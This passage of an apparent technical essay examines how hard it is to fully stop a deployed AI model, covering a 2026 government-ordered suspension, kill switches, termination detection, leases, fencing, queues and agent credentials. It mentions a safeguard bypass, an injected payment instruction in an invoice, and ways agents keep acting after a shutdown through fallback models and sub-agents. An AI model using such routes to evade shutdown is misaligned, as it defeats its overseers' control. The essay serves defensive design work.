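6. No copies left. Nobody has the weights, on disk or in memory, and getting the model back would mean training it again.

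The list runs roughly from the easiest condition to the hardest, but a company that meets one condition hasn't necessarily met those before it. For example, if all the replicas crash, no inference is running, but the gateways may still be accepting requests and queueing them. A company could also stop every agent while its own staff kept using the model for research. A company ordered only to "stop the model" will probably choose to refuse new requests, because it can do that quickly and demonstrate that it has.

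A provider can't bring about all of these conditions alone. The agents belong to its customers, and a model served through three clouds has weights in data centres the provider doesn't run. Once a developer has published a model's weights, or a thief has copied them, nobody can prove that every copy is gone.

One latch controls both stopping and restarting the press. A press has no queue of parts that another press could take over, and nobody can copy its mechanical ram.

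### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government's directive covered two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had been available for three days. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share an underlying model, which the company released on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive computer security work. The directive followed a report that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities.

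The directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time (21:21 UTC) on Friday 12 June and took effect immediately. Gateway rules could distinguish customers by key and account, but the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. It cut off everyone because no narrower rule was sure to exclude every foreign national.

The public notices came that night. *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), the monitoring service IsDown's copy of Anthropic's status notice, is timestamped 12:50 a.m. on 13 June, without a time zone. The time is probably UTC, which would put the notice about three and a half hours after the directive. If it is Eastern time, the gap was seven and a half hours.

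Amazon's cloud division, AWS, followed 36 minutes later. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces the AWS notice, which states that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" to both models for all users in all regions, and that customers can keep using the other models. The notice doesn't show when AWS finished revoking access. For AWS customers, the stop depended on a second company changing its own access rules.

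Anthropic had probably stopped accepting new requests on its own platforms within a few hours. In that time it also read a legal order, decided how to comply and wrote a public statement, so the technical change may have taken only a few minutes. The notices don't give the time of the last inference. Anthropic didn't explain in either of its two posts what happened to sessions that were open at the time, or to batch jobs that customers had already submitted.

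Refusing customers' requests is the only one of the first four conditions that Anthropic announced. Anthropic may never have stopped inference altogether, and the directive didn't require that because it only restricted who could have access. During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks harmful requests, to catch the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks it in over 99% of cases. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards. A classifier can be run on stored prompts, but a thorough test of the safeguards would probably have involved running Fable 5 too.

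The suspension didn't stop agents either. A customer whose agent used Fable 5 could keep it running by changing the model name in its configuration, as the AWS notice more or less suggested.

Restarting required new legal authority. The government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. As far as anyone outside the company can tell, only Anthropic's decision to obey the order kept the gateways closed, with no equivalent of the press's latch. That was enough in this case because the company complied despite publicly disagreeing. It would be a weak guarantee against an operator who wanted to restart, or an intruder with an operator's credentials.

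The copies survived. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back on its own products on 1 July, the day after the controls ended, and promised to restore it on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as quickly as possible. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, also reported on 1 July that global access was back. Most customers had been without the model for 19 days. Records of what they had typed also survived, because Anthropic requires customer data for Fable to be kept for 30 days.

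The suspension may not have removed the hazard, because other models seemed to have the ability that had worried the government. Anthropic tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and found that several less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could also identify them. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code that exploited one of the vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in these results.

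The episode is good evidence that a willing company can end public access to a hosted model worldwide within hours, but it provides almost no evidence of how quickly anyone could stop all inference.

### Switches that act on a whole network

A company that serves a model from dozens of sites would like one switch that works at all of them. Large network operators already have such switches, mostly to turn off a faulty feature so that everything else keeps working.

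Google used an off switch on 12 June 2025, when a fault occurred in Service Control, the system that checks whether each request to Google Cloud is authorised and within its quota. Ventrata, a Google customer, reproduces Google's incident report on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). Two weeks before the fault, Google had added code for extra quota checks, along with a switch to turn off that part of the system, described in the report as a "red-button". Engineers had introduced the code region by region as a precaution, but nothing in that period triggered the faulty part.

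At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a new policy with blank fields entered the database. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control began crashing and restarting in every region. Engineers were investigating within 2 minutes and had found the cause within 10. They had the red button ready after about 25 minutes and had finished rolling it out everywhere within 40.

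Smaller regions recovered first. In us-central1, one of the largest, recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. The restarting copies of Service Control there all read from the same database table at once and overloaded it, so engineers had to limit how many started at a time and send some of the load to other databases.

The slow region is mainly a warning about restarting, which may not matter to someone shutting down an AI model. The 40 minutes are more relevant. Engineers needed that time to find the cause, prepare the red button and roll it out. The network didn't cause the delay, since the faulty policy had reached every region in seconds. An AI company could save some of that time by preparing its own red button in advance, but someone would still have to decide that it was the right one to use.

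The outage also took down the system behind Google's public status page, and the first report appeared there about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers lost their own monitoring, which ran on Google Cloud. An operator who shuts down a large service could also lose the monitoring needed to confirm that the shutdown worked.

A kill switch caused an outage at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between websites and their visitors. Cloudflare (2025) reports that on 5 December 2025 engineers were rolling out a change to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability. An internal testing tool didn't support the change. Because the tool had no effect on customers, the engineers turned it off with the company's kill switch for misbehaving rules, which reaches every server within seconds.

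Cloudflare had used the switch several times before and followed its standard procedure for it. But the rule that ran the testing tool was an "execute" rule, which starts another set of rules, and nobody had ever used the switch on that type. The software correctly skipped the rule. A later step then looked for the rule's results, found none, and failed. Visitors to the affected websites got an error page.

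The change went out at 08:47 UTC and had reached the whole network by 08:48. Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and a minute later all traffic was back to normal. The affected customers accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's HTTP traffic. The bug had existed for years in an older version of the software that some customers' sites still used.

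Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) still defends kill switches as "a reliability feature", because systems always eventually behave in unexpected ways and operators need to be able to change them while they run. This seems right, and Cloudflare's own record supports it. But a switch's past success is evidence only that it works on the kinds of things people have used it on. Withdrawing old models on a schedule, however often, doesn't test whether a provider can suddenly withdraw its busiest one, which other products may depend on.

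After their outages, Google and Cloudflare both decided to spread global changes more slowly. Google promised to copy data between regions in stages, with time to detect problems. "Code Orange: Fail Small" (Cloudflare, 2025) proposes giving configuration changes the same health checks as new software. Such delays make sense for ordinary changes, but they would slow an emergency shutdown unless the operator kept a separate fast path for it and tested that path often.

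Both companies also want more of their checks to "fail open", which means that requests go through when the check itself breaks. This makes sense for a quota check, because letting a few customers exceed their limits does less harm than turning everyone away. But it would be wrong for the rule that blocks a withdrawn model, because a crash in the checking software would make the model available again. The lathe's safety circuit stops the machine when the circuit itself breaks. An operator can get the same behaviour from a gateway by making the shutdown rule "fail closed", but a bug in the rule could then also block models that nobody meant to stop.

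## How to know that a distributed computation has ended

After sending a stop command to every replica, an engineer still has to find out whether the work has ended. On the lathe, she could watch the spindle or read a standstill monitor. She can't observe a computation spread over many computers from any one place, and the reports those computers send her describe slightly different moments.

Computer scientists call this problem termination detection and have published methods for it since about 1980. *A taxonomy of distributed termination detection algorithms* (Matocha and Camp, 1998) sets out the usual model. Each process is either active or idle, and only active processes may send messages. An active process may become idle at any time, but an idle process becomes active only when it receives a message. Under these rules, a computation has ended when every process is idle and no message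 is in transit.

The condition about messages is easy to forget. Take the wholesaler's agent and the replica that answers it, and suppose an inspector asks each in turn whether it is idle:

1. At 12:00:00.0 the inspector asks the agent, which is waiting for the model's reply and reports that it is idle.
2. At 12:00:00.2 the replica sends its reply, which contains an instruction to pay supplier A, and becomes idle.
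3. At 12:00:00.3 the inspector asks the replica, which also reports that it is idle.
4. The inspector announces that everything has stopped.
5. At 12:00:02.0 the reply arrives after a delay in the network, and the agent pays supplier A.

Both reports were true. Asking both programs at the same instant wouldn't have helped, because for almost two seconds both really were idle. (It would also be hard to do, since separate computers have no common clock.)

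### Counting the messages twice

The natural remedy is to count messages. Each process separately counts the messages it has sent and those it has received, and a coordinator adds up the totals. In the example, the replica would have reported sending a reply that the agent had not reported receiving, so the inspector would have known that a message was still in flight.

One round of counting can also mislead. Suppose two processes, A and B, answer the coordinator only when they are idle. A is idle and reports 0 sent and 0 received. B, which is still active, then sends A a message. A wakes up, sends a message back and goes on working. B receives it, finishes its own work and reports 1 sent and 1 received. The totals match and both processes have reported being idle, but A is still working.

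The problem comes from A's message to B. A sent it after reporting, and B received it before reporting, so the totals include its receipt but not its sending. Bosilca, Bouteiller and colleagues (2021) call this an orphan message in *Revisiting Credit Distribution Algorithms for Distributed Termination Detection*. Here it cancels out B's message to A in the totals, which was counted as sent but not as received. Sturm (2002), in a set of German lecture slides titled *Verteilte Terminierung*, gives a larger example, in which four idle processes report 7 messages sent and 7 received while the computation continues.

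*Algorithms for distributed termination detection* (Mattern, 1987) presented several solutions based on counting. In the four-counter method, the coordinator collects the total numbers of messages sent and received, waits until every answer is in, and then collects both totals again. It announces termination only if all four totals are equal. Otherwise, it starts another round and compares its totals with those of the previous round.

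After the first round, A sends B one more message and becomes idle. The message arrives only after the second round.

| Round | A sent | A received | B sent | B received | Total sent | Total received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Round 2 shows that the result of round 1 was false. By round 3, B has received and processed the slow message, so the totals match again, but they differ from those of round 2. The coordinator can announce that the computation has ended only after round 4.

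The proof is short. Let R be the total received in the earlier of two successive rounds and S′ the total sent in the later one. Choose any moment t between the rounds, and let R(t) and S(t) be the true totals at that moment. Counters never go down, and nobody can receive a message before someone has sent it, so

R ≤ R(t) ≤ S(t) ≤ S′.

If R equals S′, all four numbers must be equal. R(t) = S(t) means that no message was in flight at t. R = R(t) means that no process had received a message since its earlier report. Every process was idle when it made that report, so all of them were still idle at t. Comparing R with S′ is therefore enough to show that the computation has ended, as *A Survey of Parallel A\** (2017) notes in its account of Mattern's work.

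The announcement comes late, because the computation had already ended by the end of round 3. The delay does no harm, since under the rules an ended computation can't restart by itself. In *Distributed Snapshots*, Chandy and Lamport use the term "stable property" for a condition that stays true once it becomes true. The lathe's standstill is stable in the same sense.

### Trees and snapshots

Repeatedly polling every process can generate a lot of extra traffic. According to Matocha and Camp, many methods that do this need, in the worst case, about one round of polling for each message of the original computation. With 50 processes and 1,000 messages, that would be on the order of 50,000 extra messages.

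*Termination detection for diffusing computations* (Dijkstra and Scholten, 1979) presents a method for detecting the end of a computation that starts at one process and spreads as processes pass subtasks to others. For each original message, the receiver must send back exactly one extra message, called a signal. Each process counts the signals it has yet to receive for the messages it sent.

Suppose a root process gives a job to P, which passes parts of it to Q and R, and Q then asks R for help. P's message reaches R while R is idle, so P becomes R's parent. R can return Q's signal at once, but it signals P only after it has finished its work and received a signal for every message it sent. Q does the same before signalling P, and P before signalling the root. The active processes therefore always form a tree, which shrinks from its outer branches inwards. When the root has finished its own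 work and received all its signals, the whole computation has ended. Dijkstra and Scholten proved that the root can't reach this state before the computation ends, and that it always reaches it within a bounded number of steps afterwards.

This method suits an agent that delegates work to other agents, because each one only has to track the messages it exchanges. But if a program in the tree crashes, its parent never gets the signal it is waiting for, and the root never announces that the computation has ended.

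Chandy and Lamport's method takes a snapshot of the entire system while it runs. One process records its own state and immediately sends a special message, called a marker, on each of its outgoing channels. When another process receives its first marker, it records its state and sends out markers too. On each of its other incoming channels, it then records the ordinary messages that arrive before that channel's marker, which are the messages that were in flight. Each channel must deliver messages in the order they were sent, because the marker separates those that belong to the snapshot from those that came later.

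The system may never have been in exactly the recorded state, but this doesn't matter for a stable property such as termination. If the snapshot contains only idle processes and empty channels, the computation had ended by the time the snapshot was complete.

### What these methods take for granted

All three methods assume that every process doing the work takes part in the detection. The four-counter coordinator needs a complete list of processes. The tree method doesn't need one, but every process that receives work has to send its signals. If someone copies the agent to another computer and starts it there, the copy's messages don't appear in any count.

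The methods also assume a reliable network. A lost message prevents an announcement that the computation has ended, because the total received never catches up with the total sent. A duplicate is more dangerous. If the receiver counts both copies, the totals can match while another message is still in flight, and further rounds will not reveal it. Programs that communicate over the internet often resend a request when no answer comes, so they have to number their messages and discard duplicates.

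The standard model requires idle processes to stay idle until a message arrives, but many real programs have timers. An agent that sleeps until midnight and then checks for new invoices would report all evening that it is idle. Sturm's slides list such events as a problem for the model. One solution is to treat a timer as a message that the process has sent to itself and not yet received. Requests from outside cause a similar problem, so a provider should close its gateways before it starts counting.

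Finally, these methods work only if the processes report their status correctly. A program with a bug, or one under an intruder's control, can report that it is idle while it is still working. Cutting power to a lathe stops it no matter what its control program does, and none of these methods is independent of the software in that way.

A provider can probably satisfy most of these assumptions inside its own clusters, since it installs the software and knows which computers it owns. Bosilca and colleagues mention that a scientific computing system called MADNESS already uses the four-counter method. But the provider can't make the wholesaler's agent or the bank's computers report their counters.

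The algorithms are also easy to get wrong. Mattern's paper includes a late note that an algorithm published the year before was incorrect. In *A Fault-Tolerant Version of Safra's Termination Detection Algorithm*, Fokkink, Karlos and Tatman (2026) present a method that works even when computers crash. When they checked an earlier published version by computer, they found a subtle bug. They had tested that version on networks of up to 144 nodes, and the only comparable experiment they knew of had gone up to 2,048.

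### When a computer doesn't answer

Suppose the engineer tells 40 replicas to stop, and 39 confirm that they have. She can't tell from the missing reply whether the fortieth has crashed, is slow, or is cut off from the network. If it has crashed, it isn't running the model, but otherwise it may still be generating text.

Operators usually set a time limit. Each computer might send a short "still alive" message, known as a heartbeat, every second, and the others might treat it as dead after ten seconds of silence. If a busy computer freezes for 12 seconds, the others will wrongly treat it as dead. A longer limit makes this mistake rarer, but no limit rules it out if messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive.

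The best-known theorem in this area concerns a related problem, consensus, in which several processes must agree on one value, such as yes or no. In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) assumed that the network eventually delivers every message but may take arbitrarily long to do so. They proved that if even one process may fail, every protocol that never gives a wrong answer has a possible run in which the processes never decide. The proof constructs such a run by repeatedly timing delays to keep the outcome open. Consensus can be solved when delays have a known limit.

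Tushar Chandra and Sam Toueg showed in 1996 that processes need only a little extra information to reach consensus. They gave each process a failure detector, a component that lists the processes it suspects of having crashed. The detectors can make any number of mistakes, and consensus is still possible if most processes keep working, every detector eventually and permanently suspects every crashed process, and from some point on at least one working process is on no detector's list.

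Confirming a shutdown requires more accurate crash detection than consensus does, since in consensus a wrong suspicion only causes delay. In termination detection, treating a live process as dead can lead to a false announcement that the work has ended. Fokkink and colleagues write that detecting termination despite crashes generally requires a perfect failure detector, one that never reports a working computer as crashed and eventually detects every crash. Engineers can build one if they know upper limits on network delay and processing time, and if the computers' clocks don't drift too far apart.

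Crashes also change what it means for a computation to have ended. In Fokkink and colleagues' definition, it has ended when every surviving process is idle and every message still in flight either is addressed to a crashed process or will be ignored because its receiver has detected that the sender crashed.

These results mean that if message delays have no known limit and computers can fail, no method that relies only on messages can guarantee that someone ordering a shutdown will be able to confirm, within a fixed time, that every process has stopped. The processes may still stop. The silent replica could have stopped half a second after the command went out, with only its confirmation lost. A replica can also obey the command as soon as it arrives, without waiting for agreement.

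Despite these theorems, the engineer will usually get all 40 answers almost at once, because most messages inside a data centre arrive within milliseconds. She can also walk over to the fortieth computer and check it.

### Leases

Engineers have ways to work without knowing whether a computer that has stopped responding is still running. One is the lease, a permission to act that expires unless it is renewed. The issuer can stop the holder by refusing to renew the lease. A cut cable also stops the holder, as in the lathe's safety circuit, because renewals no longer reach it.

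How long the issuer has to wait depends on the clocks. Suppose a lease lasts 60 seconds and any clock may run up to 1% fast or slow. In the worst case the holder's clock is slow, so it shows 60 seconds only after

60 / 0.99 ≈ 60.6 seconds

of real time. The issuer's clock may be fast. To be certain that 60.6 real seconds have gone by, the issuer has to wait until its own clock shows

60.6 × 1.01 ≈ 61.2 seconds.

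For a lease of length L and a clock error of e, the issuer waits L(1 + e)/(1 − e). Both clocks only have to run at nearly the right speed, and they don't need to agree on the time of day.

The holder must count from when it sent its renewal request, and the issuer from when it granted the last renewal, which is always later. Network delay then only shortens the time the holder has left. If the holder instead counted from when the grant arrived, a grant delayed five seconds by the network would let it run five seconds too long.

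After 61.2 seconds, the issuer can treat the lease as over without hearing from the holder. The method depends on clock error, which engineers can measure, instead of message delay, which is unknown and may have no limit.

Leases make a service depend on the system that issues them. If that system fails and nobody can renew, every holder stops within about a minute, even if nobody wanted it to. Longer leases can keep the service running through such failures. With a one-hour lease, the service survives a 50-minute fault if every holder renewed just before it began, but a replica that has lost contact may then take just over an hour to stop when operators want it to. For a model that someone might need to withdraw quickly, a lease of a few minutes seems a reasonable compromise, though it would require a very dependable issuer. Researchers have also proposed building expiring licences into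 the chips themselves.

A lease still relies on the holder to check its clock and stop, and even software written to obey the lease can fail to stop in time. Suppose the wholesaler's payment program checks its lease, finds five seconds left, and prepares to send a transfer. The operating system then suspends the program for two minutes, perhaps to move it to another computer. When the program resumes, it sends the transfer almost two minutes after the lease expired. Checking again just before sending would make this less likely, but the system could still suspend the program between that check and the transfer. The transfer could also leave on time and then be delayed in the network until after the lease expired.

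### Fencing off a process that may still be running

A late action does no damage if the receiving system rejects it. To make this possible, the issuer gives each lease a fencing token, a number higher than all earlier ones. The holder attaches the token to every request, and the resource, such as a payments database, stores the highest token it has received and rejects any request with a lower one.

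Suppose the payment program has token 33 when it freezes. Its lease expires, and the issuer gives a new lease with token 34 to a replacement, which pays supplier A. The database records 34. When the old program resumes and tries to pay supplier A again, the database compares 33 with 34 and rejects the payment. The old program may still be running, but it can no longer change the database.

In this example, the replacement's request brings the higher number to the database. In a shutdown there is no replacement, so the database would keep accepting requests numbered 33. The issuer must therefore contact the database directly and raise the minimum to 34. If the database confirms the change, the engineer knows that no later request from the old program will succeed, wherever that program is and whether or not it answers.

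Fencing only protects resources that check the tokens. The database's owner has to build in the check, and the operators of most outside services, including the wholesaler's bank, have no reason to check another company's lease numbers. Fencing also doesn't stop the process itself, so a fenced replica can keep producing text.

A blunter method is to cut the computer's power. Engineers who run clusters of servers call this STONITH, short for "shoot the other node in the head". It is common where two servers share a disk and only one may write to it at a time. When the active server stops responding, whatever the cause, the standby server sends a command to the switch that controls the active server's power. It takes over the disk only after the switch confirms that the power is off.

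For a single computer, STONITH restores the method that works on the lathe, which is cutting the power. The server depends on a supply that someone can cut, its stored energy runs out quickly, and confirmation of the shutdown doesn't come from the software that has to stop.

The engineer still has to know which outlet feeds which server. Many servers have two power supplies on separate circuits, and she has to cut both. Two servers that lose contact may each try to switch off the other, so larger clusters let only a group with a majority of the members switch off other servers. If the power switch doesn't respond either, the standby server has to wait, or a person has to pull the plugs. Messages that the server sent before it lost power still arrive.

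### The Xerox worm

Researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center once had to stop a program that was spreading between computers, and they didn't know which ones it was on. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes how they had deliberately built programs that ran on several machines at once. The centre had more than 100 Alto computers on an Ethernet, an early local network, and many of them did nothing at night except test their own memory.

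Shoch and Hupp called such a program a worm and each of its running copies a segment. To grow, a segment checked the other computers one by one until it found an idle one, then sent it a request to restart over the network and a copy of the worm to load. The segments regularly sent each other status reports. If one stopped reporting for too long, the rest assumed it had failed and started a new segment on another computer, much as an orchestrator replaces a lost replica.

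One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running on a few machines. When they came back the next morning, dozens of computers had crashed. If someone restarted one of them, it briefly ran its memory test before the worm took it over and crashed it again. Shoch and Hupp suspected that a copy had become corrupted on its way between machines, so that each new segment failed as soon as it started. The worm still had fewer segments than it was meant to have, so the surviving ones kept searching for more machines. Nobody could tell which computers the surviving segments were running on, and some of the machines were in locked rooms.

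The researchers had vaguely worried about something like this beforehand and had built an emergency exit into the worm. They used a separate program to send a special packet over the network with an instruction for every running segment to stop, whatever else it was doing. All the worm's activity stopped, leaving about 100 dead machines around the building that people had to restart.

The researchers could stop the worm without a list of its segments because they could send the packet to every computer on the network. The worm existed only in the computers' working memory, and its designers had left out the software for writing to local disks, so a stopped segment left no copy on its machine to start again. The researchers could also check whether the stop had worked, because a computer on the Ethernet of that time could listen to all the traffic on the cable, including the reports a running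 segment sent and its searches for idle machines.

They were also fairly lucky that every surviving segment still had working code to receive and execute the command. If the corruption had damaged that code instead of the start-up code, they would have had to find the remaining segments, get the doors unlocked and switch off the computers by hand.

Later worms showed how easily a program can mistake a lack of messages for a sign that another program has stopped. Shoch and Hupp describe a worm with two segments at opposite ends of a cable. If someone disconnects the repeater in the middle, each segment stops receiving messages from the other, treats it as stopped and starts a replacement. When the connection returns, there are two complete worms. Some worms also grew because a fault let messages through in only one direction, so one segment received normal reports while another wrongly treated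 a segment as missing.

Shoch and Hupp improved the worms' stability by having the segments exchange more information. A segment that kept having trouble receiving reports would assume that it was at fault and shut itself down. They also wrote a "worm watcher", a separate program that monitored the network and could shrink or shut down any worm that grew past a set limit. After the test period, their worms ran without trouble until someone deliberately stopped them, in one case after more than a month.

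## Queued jobs, running agents and actions already taken

Killing the program that does a queued job usually just postpones the job. In termination detection, a message counts as in flight until a process receives it. A job in the wholesaler's invoice queue is such a message, and it can stay in flight for days. Even if an engineer kills every worker and every replica of the model in that time, the job will still be in the queue when someone starts a new worker.

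Engineers build queues this way so that a crashed computer doesn't lose anyone's work, and a queue can't distinguish a crash from a deliberate kill. In Amazon's Simple Queue Service (SQS), a worker that requests a job gets a copy, and the service hides the original from other workers for a period called the visibility timeout, which is 30 seconds by default and at most 12 hours. The worker has to delete the job after finishing it. If it doesn't do so before the timeout ends, the job reappears and another worker can take it.

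### A job whose worker dies halfway

Here is what can happen to invoice 17 with the default timeout:

1. At 18:00:00 worker A receives the job, and the queue hides it until 18:00:30.
2. At 18:00:12 worker A gets the model's reply and sends the payment to the bank.
3. At 18:00:13 an engineer kills worker A, which hasn't yet deleted the job.
4. At 18:00:30 the job reappears in the queue.
5. At 18:00:31 worker B receives the job and pays the supplier a second time.

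If the engineer had killed worker A at 18:00:05, worker B's payment would have been the only one, and redelivery would have worked as intended. The queue treats both cases alike because it has no record of what happened at the bank. Worker A could delete the job before paying, but then a kill between the two steps would leave the invoice unpaid. Neither order prevents both duplicate and missed payments, because the deletion and the payment happen in separate systems.

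A job can also run twice without anyone shutting anything down. If the model takes 40 seconds to answer, the job reappears in the queue while worker A is still waiting, and both workers pay. Worker A can request more time from the queue, but not if the worker has frozen. SQS's standard queues also occasionally deliver a job twice, and Amazon tells customers to design for this.

The usual protection is an idempotency key, a unique label that the worker attaches to the payment, such as the invoice number. If the bank receives the same key again, it returns the first result instead of paying again. This resembles fencing, except that the bank rejects a repeated job instead of an outdated worker. The protection lasts only as long as the bank stores the key. If the bank deletes keys after 24 hours and someone shuts down all the workers for two days right after step 3, the restarted service pays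 invoice 17 again.

SQS keeps an unfinished job for four days by default and 14 days at most. The suspension of Fable 5 lasted 19 days, so a customer who switched off the workers and waited would have lost the earliest jobs. If the workers had stayed on, each attempt would have failed and the job would have reappeared in the queue. A customer can limit the number of attempts, after which SQS moves the job to a "dead-letter queue" for inspection. With a limit of five attempts and a 30-second timeout, a job would be moved after about two and a half minutes. The customer can later send all those jobs back to the main queue at once.

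To cancel the work itself, someone has to empty the queues. SQS has a purge command that deletes everything in one queue and takes up to a minute. It can't take back a job that a worker has already received or stop the bookkeeping system from adding more invoices. The wholesaler should therefore stop the bookkeeping system from adding jobs, then stop the workers, and only then purge the main queue and the dead-letter queue.

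### Retries, schedules and batches

Programs that call a model usually retry failed requests. OpenAI's and Anthropic's client libraries retry twice by default after a lost connection or a server error, and other layers of the software may retry too. If the library makes three attempts at each request, the agent's own code tries the failing step three times, and the queue delivers the job for an invoice five times, that one invoice can produce 3 × 3 × 5 = 45 requests.

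If a gateway refuses a request for a withdrawn model with a reply that means "temporarily unavailable", well-written clients will retry, and thousands of them may keep doing so for as long as the suspension lasts. The libraries these clients use generally don't retry after a reply that means "no such model".

Scheduled jobs can start again without a failed request to trigger them. Kubernetes can start a job at fixed times, such as every midnight, and an operator can suspend the schedule. According to its documentation, suspension doesn't affect a job that has already started. Kubernetes counts runs due during the suspension as missed and schedules them as soon as the suspension ends, unless the operator has set a deadline for late starts. An operator who lifts a suspension to check one setting could accidentally start a missed payment run.

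Batch services accept large numbers of requests and process them when there is spare capacity. Anthropic's service accepts up to 100,000 requests in one batch. Most batches finish within an hour, and any request still unprocessed after 24 hours expires. A customer can cancel a batch before it ends. The batch then enters a "canceling" state, in which the service may still complete requests that it can't interrupt. If it can't interrupt any of the remaining requests, they may all still finish. The customer gets the results of every request that finished.

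These rules change the earlier estimate of how long a model keeps running after a provider closes its gateways. Without a batch queue, the last inference ends after p + r, the time for the command to spread plus the longest reply. If there is a batch queue and the provider leaves it alone, the limit is roughly p + 24 hours. The provider can drop the batches itself, but someone has to remember to do it. Customers can download results until 29 days after they created the batch, so a model's output may keep reaching them for weeks after its last computation.

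### When the model stops answering

When the provider withdraws the model, the wholesaler's agent gets an error message instead of a reply. The model makes no further decisions. What happens next depends on how the harness, the program around the model, was written. It may exit, wait and try again, alert an employee, or send the same request to a different model. Some companies run the harness for their customers and can stop it directly, but here it runs on the wholesaler's computer.

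An agent with many invoices to read may also start sub-agents, each running its own loop on part of the work. Stopping the parent doesn't necessarily stop them. Sub-agents that run inside the parent's process end with it. On Linux, a separate process normally keeps running after its parent ends, and a sub-agent on another computer isn't affected.

By the time the model stops answering, the agent may also have set things up elsewhere that never needed the model again.

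| What the agent started or left behind | Does it need the withdrawn model? | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Its own loop | Only until it switches to another | The wholesaler |
| A sub-agent that uses another company's model | No | The wholesaler or the other company |
| A script on a rented server | No | The wholesaler or the server's owner |
| A weekly standing order at the bank | No | The wholesaler or the bank |
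| An access key it created on an outside service | No | The service, or an account holder there |
| An email to a supplier | No | Nobody, though the wholesaler can send a correction |

Switching models is easy because the agent resends the whole history with every request. The replacement receives the same instructions and invoices and a record of each payment so far, so it can continue where the previous model stopped. Programs that route requests between providers often accept a list of fallback models, so the switch may happen in under a second without human involvement.

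Any problem in the history also carries over to the replacement model. If someone hid an instruction to send money to a new account in an invoice, and the first model began to follow it, the second model reads both the instruction and the steps already taken. It may refuse or continue. A provider can't end this by withdrawing one model, but the wholesaler can by stopping the loop.

OpenAI published the white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* in December 2023, when agents were mostly experimental. It describes interruptibility, the ability to turn an agent off, as a crude but important backstop. The paper recommends that users always be able to start a graceful shutdown, either of the whole agent or of one kind of action, for example by withdrawing the agent's financial credentials. It also calls for fallback procedures, because an agent stopped halfway through arranging a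 meeting may have invited only some of the participants, and someone has to notify them.

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and colleagues propose shared systems for rolling back an agent's actions, which would require the cooperation of the services where the agent acted. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes training that rewards models for recognising a broken or impossible task and then asking for clarification or stopping safely. This training may reduce the need for emergency stops, but unlike a safety relay, it relies on the behaviour of the model that may need to be stopped.

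### Withdrawing credentials

Revoking an agent's credentials is often the most useful way to stop it from acting, since this works even if nobody can find the program loop that runs it. A program that can no longer log in to the bank can't make payments, whichever model it uses and wherever it runs. How soon the revocation takes effect depends on how the outside service checks the credentials.

With an ordinary key, the service looks up each request's key in a list, so deleting the key from the list ends its use almost at once. Many large systems instead use signed tokens, which carry their own expiry time. The service checks the signature and the clock without contacting the issuer. This is faster, but a stolen or unwanted token normally works until it expires, even if the issuer has withdrawn it. After the issuer stops issuing tokens, it may have to wait up to a full token lifetime for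 the remaining ones to expire.

In Amazon's cloud, a program that takes on a role gets temporary credentials that last one hour by default. An administrator can set this to anything from 15 minutes to 12 hours. To end access before the credentials expire, an administrator can add a rule that refuses every session of the role that began before a chosen time. A short-lived token works like a lease, but has the advantage that the outside service enforces the expiry, not the program that holds the token.

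The wait is at most an hour only if the agent can't get new tokens. Many systems also issue a longer-lived refresh token, which a program exchanges for fresh short-lived ones. If responders revoke only the current token, the agent can replace it almost immediately. An agent with administrator rights is a bigger problem because it can create new accounts and keys that stay valid after the original is gone. Responders have to find those too, and they should start with the accounts that can create others.

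### Actions that need another action

Revoking the bank credential stops the next payment but doesn't bring back the last one. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a standard approach to this problem in *Sagas* (1987), a paper on long database transactions. They divide a long task into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ and give each step, except the last, a compensating step C that undoes its effect as far as possible. If the task fails after step j, the system runs

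T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁.

For the wholesaler, T₁ might reserve warehouse space, T₂ pay the supplier and T₃ confirm the delivery date. If someone stops the agent after T₂, C₂ requests a refund from the supplier and C₁ releases the warehouse space.

Compensation differs from undoing. Other people may have acted on the payment before the refund, and the supplier may keep a fee or refuse to refund it. Some actions, such as sending a customer list to a stranger, have no compensation. Designers can reduce the damage from a sudden stop by putting such steps after everything that could fail.

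Compensating steps also need a running program with valid credentials. If an engineer kills the agent, revokes its keys and deletes its history, no program is left to release the warehouse space, and nobody may remember that the agent reserved it. The lathe's category 1 stop has a similar constraint, because the drive needs power to slow the spindle. A careful operator would log every action outside the agent's control and have a separate program, with its own narrower credentials, carry out the compensating steps. That program needs to be simple enough to trust when something else has gone wrong.

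### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, lost over $460 million because it couldn't stop its software quickly enough. The most detailed public account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

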